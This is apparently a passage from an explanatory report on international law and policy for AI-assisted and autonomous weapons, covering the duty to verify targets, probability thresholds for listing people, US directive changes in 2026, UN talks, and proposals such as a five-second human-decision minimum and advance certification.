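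Russia, China and most European states are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. According to Wolf, the duty to verify is probably part of customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty.

States disagree about when to presume that a person is a civilian. The Pentagon long denied in its law of war manual that customary law contains such a presumption. In July 2023 it revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. According to the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law, Israel held that the presumption applies only when a field commander has "significant" doubt, not when there is just a slight possibility of error. Some parties to Additional Protocol I, the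 treaty that contains the presumption, have also narrowed it. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption covers only substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the duty to protect one's own troops.

### Why the rules give no number

Wolf points out that evidence about a target only ever yields a probability, so no attack would be lawful if "doubt" meant any chance of error. The required probability must therefore be below 100 per cent, but neither the treaty nor the American, Israeli and British readings specify what it is.

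The required probability of being a fighter greatly affects whom the system would list, as the table shows. The table uses the invented population from the Lavender calculation, with 40,000 fighters among 2 million people, and a classifier that separates the two groups as well as the one in that calculation.

| Probability required for each person | Fighters listed | Civilians listed |
|---|---|---|
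| 50% | 32,900 (82%) | 3,200 |
| 90% | 25,500 (64%) | 440 |
| 99% | 15,800 (39%) | 36 |

Article 50 applies to each person individually, so a list's average accuracy cannot satisfy it. On the same assumptions, the names at the end of a list that is 90 per cent correct overall each have only about a 46 per cent chance of belonging to a fighter. A commander who applied the reported average to everyone on such a list would attack some people who were more likely to be civilians than not.

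The duty to verify does not set a time in seconds either. It requires what is "feasible", which states generally take to mean practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. The fast missile in the earlier time budget left about four seconds for a decision, so hardly any new check is feasible once the object appears, though the defender could have tested its radar and IFF beforehand. If the target is a building that will still be there next week, taking a new photograph is feasible in most circumstances.

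### Verification at every stage

Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage at which a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians, including choices people make before the software proposes anyone as a target.

| Stage | Possible mistake | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method | The software mislabels more civilians than a slower human method | Use the slower method |
| Choosing features | The chosen signs are common among civilians | Measure the false positives and find a better combination |
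| Choosing the cut-off | Too few signs are enough to list someone | Require a closer match |
| Human confirmation | The reviewer accepts the software's errors | Check a feature that the software did not use |
| Locating the target | The system finds the wrong person | Require stronger evidence of identity |

Wolf supports this reading with an example in which lawyers and analysts carefully establish that a factory is a lawful target, but the attackers fly too high to distinguish it from civilian factories nearby. If the duty covered only the decision about the factory's status, the attackers could lawfully be careless in identifying it, which would undo that work. A United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also described the duty as covering both collecting intelligence and identifying targets during operations.

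Choosing features for software is difficult because a feature may not itself make a person a lawful target. Carrying ammunition for an armed group can do so, but frequently changing phones cannot. Changing phones is a proxy, useful only if it correlates with something that does make the person a target. Wolf accepts that several weak proxies may together provide strong evidence. In one of Wolf's examples, 99 per cent of the people who show every proxy are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every one. If the software also listed people who show most of the proxies, it would find more fighters but also list more civilians.

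On Wolf's interpretation, a check is feasible, and so legally required, if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. Suppose a slower calculation would halve the number of false positives among 1,000 proposed targets. If 200 of the targets were wrong, it would remove 100 errors, but if only 10 were wrong, it would remove five. The law could therefore require the slower calculation for an inaccurate system but not for an accurate one.

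This test makes the legal reasoning clearer, but it requires deciding how much military delay is acceptable to save a civilian life, which the treaty does not specify. The cost-based threshold has the same gap. A force could also avoid burdensome precautions by never measuring how many civilians its system mislabels. Wolf treats that measurement as the first precaution, since nobody can judge the benefit of the others without it.

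### Self-defence and forces declared hostile

Rules of engagement, the orders that determine when a force may fire, can shorten the decision. American standing rules let a unit defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force, without asking a higher command. The crew must judge what an object is about to do, but may not have to establish whose it is.

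This saves a call to headquarters, but near a friendly airfield or air route, an approach, a descent and radio silence are weak evidence of intent. In the Tornado shootdown, the evidence of intent came from the software's wrong label.

When a senior authority has declared an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members as soon as they have positively identified them, even if they are doing nothing threatening. Troops then have only to establish identity before firing, so a wrong label leads more directly to an attack on the wrong target. American forces have commonly defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the target is legitimate, which also sets no numerical threshold.

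The duty to verify applies under both arrangements. An air-defence crew with a self-defence rule must still use the seconds it has to check the threat, and a force with a declared enemy must still establish that a particular person belongs to that enemy.

### The American directive and the changes of 2026

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define an appropriate level. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns about these weapons. The American government regards the flexibility as deliberate, because a ship's missile defence and a weapon searching a city for targets need different amounts of human involvement.

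Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before forces receive them. Weapons for supervised defence against time-critical or saturation attacks are exempt from this review but still require human judgement. A commander can presumably meet that requirement by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode, without reviewing each shot. The weapon must also finish its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get operator input.

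In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* warned that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the human-judgement requirement. Later accounts still treat the requirement as in force. But in April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In current systems, according to the doctrine, a human initiates actions. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

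In June President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems, but it does not specify any change to the clause on human judgement. The deadline fell in early September, but on 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the rule. No replacement appears to have become public since.

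American allies use similarly open wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, quotes a British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO standard of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A review of five seconds or five days could satisfy any of these phrases.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to draw up an international instrument within two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the group of experts drafting the instrument will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of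 2026.

Khaama Press reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

The disagreement is partly about how to word the threshold for human involvement. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by two academics, reports that in March more than 70 states supported a binding standard such as "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argued that existing law already demands judgement where it matters, and that fixed standards would handicap forces whose enemies ignore them. The two academics think this flexible approach may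 work in short, narrow engagements but doubt that it can last through a long campaign with thousands of machine-generated targets. They recommend adding minimum review procedures.

The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on all others.

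### A minimum time for human decisions

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. The group says five seconds is necessary for judgement but not sufficient, because operators also need training and a display that shows the basis of the machine's recommendation. The rule would also make human approval the default and require the military to justify each exception.

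The number has weak support. The group holds that people cannot build minimal awareness of a situation in less than about three seconds and gain little after about seven. It relies on a report about combat identification and a laboratory study of driving by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in which 34 people watched short animated traffic scenes and then reconstructed them. Their memory of the cars' positions stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of the cars' relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds, and speed is one of the main ways to tell a missile from an aircraft. Kaza's volunteers, who had to check several facts about each track, needed 9 to 15 seconds.

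The group's main historical examples are the Patriot shootdowns. A five-second pause might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, because that launch resulted from a misunderstood order. But the Patriot would probably qualify for the exemption, so the rule might not have applied to the accidents that inspired it.

A minimum review time also cannot ensure that anyone uses the time. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. The officers who described Lavender reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, four times the proposed minimum.

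### Certifying the system in advance

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), by a former Navy fighter pilot and professor of robotics, argues by contrast that hurried humans are too unreliable to be the main safeguard. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board, although a controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

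Under the proposal, a senior person certifies in advance that a target is legitimate under specified conditions, and tests must show that the weapon can identify it better than a human could in similar circumstances. In 2019, the former pilot thought the Tomahawk missile met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but that machine vision was far too unreliable for moving ones. Software has improved since then, so that judgement needs new tests. The former pilot also argues that armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that proved clearly superior.

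A system may catch more threats than a human but also mislabel more harmless objects. Whether it is then "better than a human" depends on the relative harm of missed threats and false alarms. The comparison also depends on how busy the human is. In Kaza's trial, the machine's "hostile" label was much weaker evidence than that of a person with ten objects to classify, but slightly stronger than that of a person with 15. A manufacturer could therefore pass the test by comparing its system with an overloaded person.

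Showing that errors are rare also requires very large tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system mislabels fewer than one in 5,000 harmless objects, testers need about 15,000 independent examples without an error. Recordings of ordinary air traffic could supply these. Showing that the system catches at least 99 per cent of missiles takes about 300 realistic attacks without a miss, and testers may have no example of the enemy's newest missile. According to the 2019 article, engineers did not know how to predict when a vision system would make a mistake.

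Certification can also lapse as conditions change, so someone has to keep measuring performance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, but the office responsible for teaching the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

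Certification and a minimum decision time are compatible. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, including a document that lists each system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses.

### Limiting where, when and against what a system may act

In a 2021 position paper, the Red Cross proposed restricting the conditions under which autonomous weapons are used. It would limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and their use to places without civilians. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require human supervision with a chance to intervene.

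Such limits can improve decisions without a better sensor, because they raise the base rate of threats. In the worked example with 40,000 harmless objects and ten threats, a system with a d′ of 3 caught four threats and raised 22 false alarms. Suppose that closing the airspace removes 99 per cent of the harmless objects. With misses and false alarms weighted as before, the required likelihood ratio falls from 200 to 2, and the system catches nine threats and raises 17 false alarms. But each of the 400 remaining harmless aircraft now has about a 4 per cent chance of being labelled a threat, up from 0.055 per cent. A closure could therefore be very dangerous for pilots who have not heard about it.

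The main objection to such limits is that a defender often cannot choose the place or time of an attack. A ship escorting tankers has to operate near civilian traffic, and an enemy that knows the limits can attack from outside them. Supporters can reply that the rules could still allow defence outside the limits if a person approves each shot, but this works only when there is time for approval.

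### The proposals in three engagements

The table applies the proposals to the slow and fast missiles from the earlier time budget and to a planned strike on a building.

| | Slow missile, 51 seconds to decide | Fast missile, 4 seconds to decide | Planned strike, days to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second minimum | Leaves 46 seconds | Prevents a launch in time unless the system is exempt | Adds almost nothing |
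| Certification | Supports the human check | Replaces most of the human check | Must cover the target data as well as the weapon |
| Limits on use | Reduce the number of harmless objects | Confine automatic fire to places and times with few harmless objects | Can exclude some targets until someone checks again |

The five-second rule would be easy to follow against a single slow missile. If ten tracks appeared together and one operator reviewed each for five seconds, the reviews would take 50 of the 51 seconds. If the law only delayed all ten launches by the same five seconds, the operator would have half a second per track. The proposal would therefore have to specify whether the five seconds are a delay before launch or review time for each target.

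For the fast missile, certification matters most. Honest testing of the sensor in the earlier example, which caught about 14 per cent of fast missiles, would show that it was inadequate at any threshold. The force would then have to obtain earlier warning, clear the surrounding airspace, or openly accept either more false alarms or more missed missiles.

In a planned strike, a certified weapon can accurately hit the wrong target. The Tomahawks at Minab struck the building that planners had chosen. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because faulty maps and a poor review had produced the wrong coordinates, about 500 yards from the intended warehouse. The former pilot considers the Belgrade error a failure to certify the target, which people could have corrected in the days or weeks before the attack.

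Limiting the use of old records would address this more directly. A force could bar strikes on any fixed site until someone had checked its record against a photograph from the past month. That would delay some attacks and might let people or equipment escape. The rule would also need stricter enforcement than the reported warnings about old records before the Iran war, which commanders sometimes overrode.
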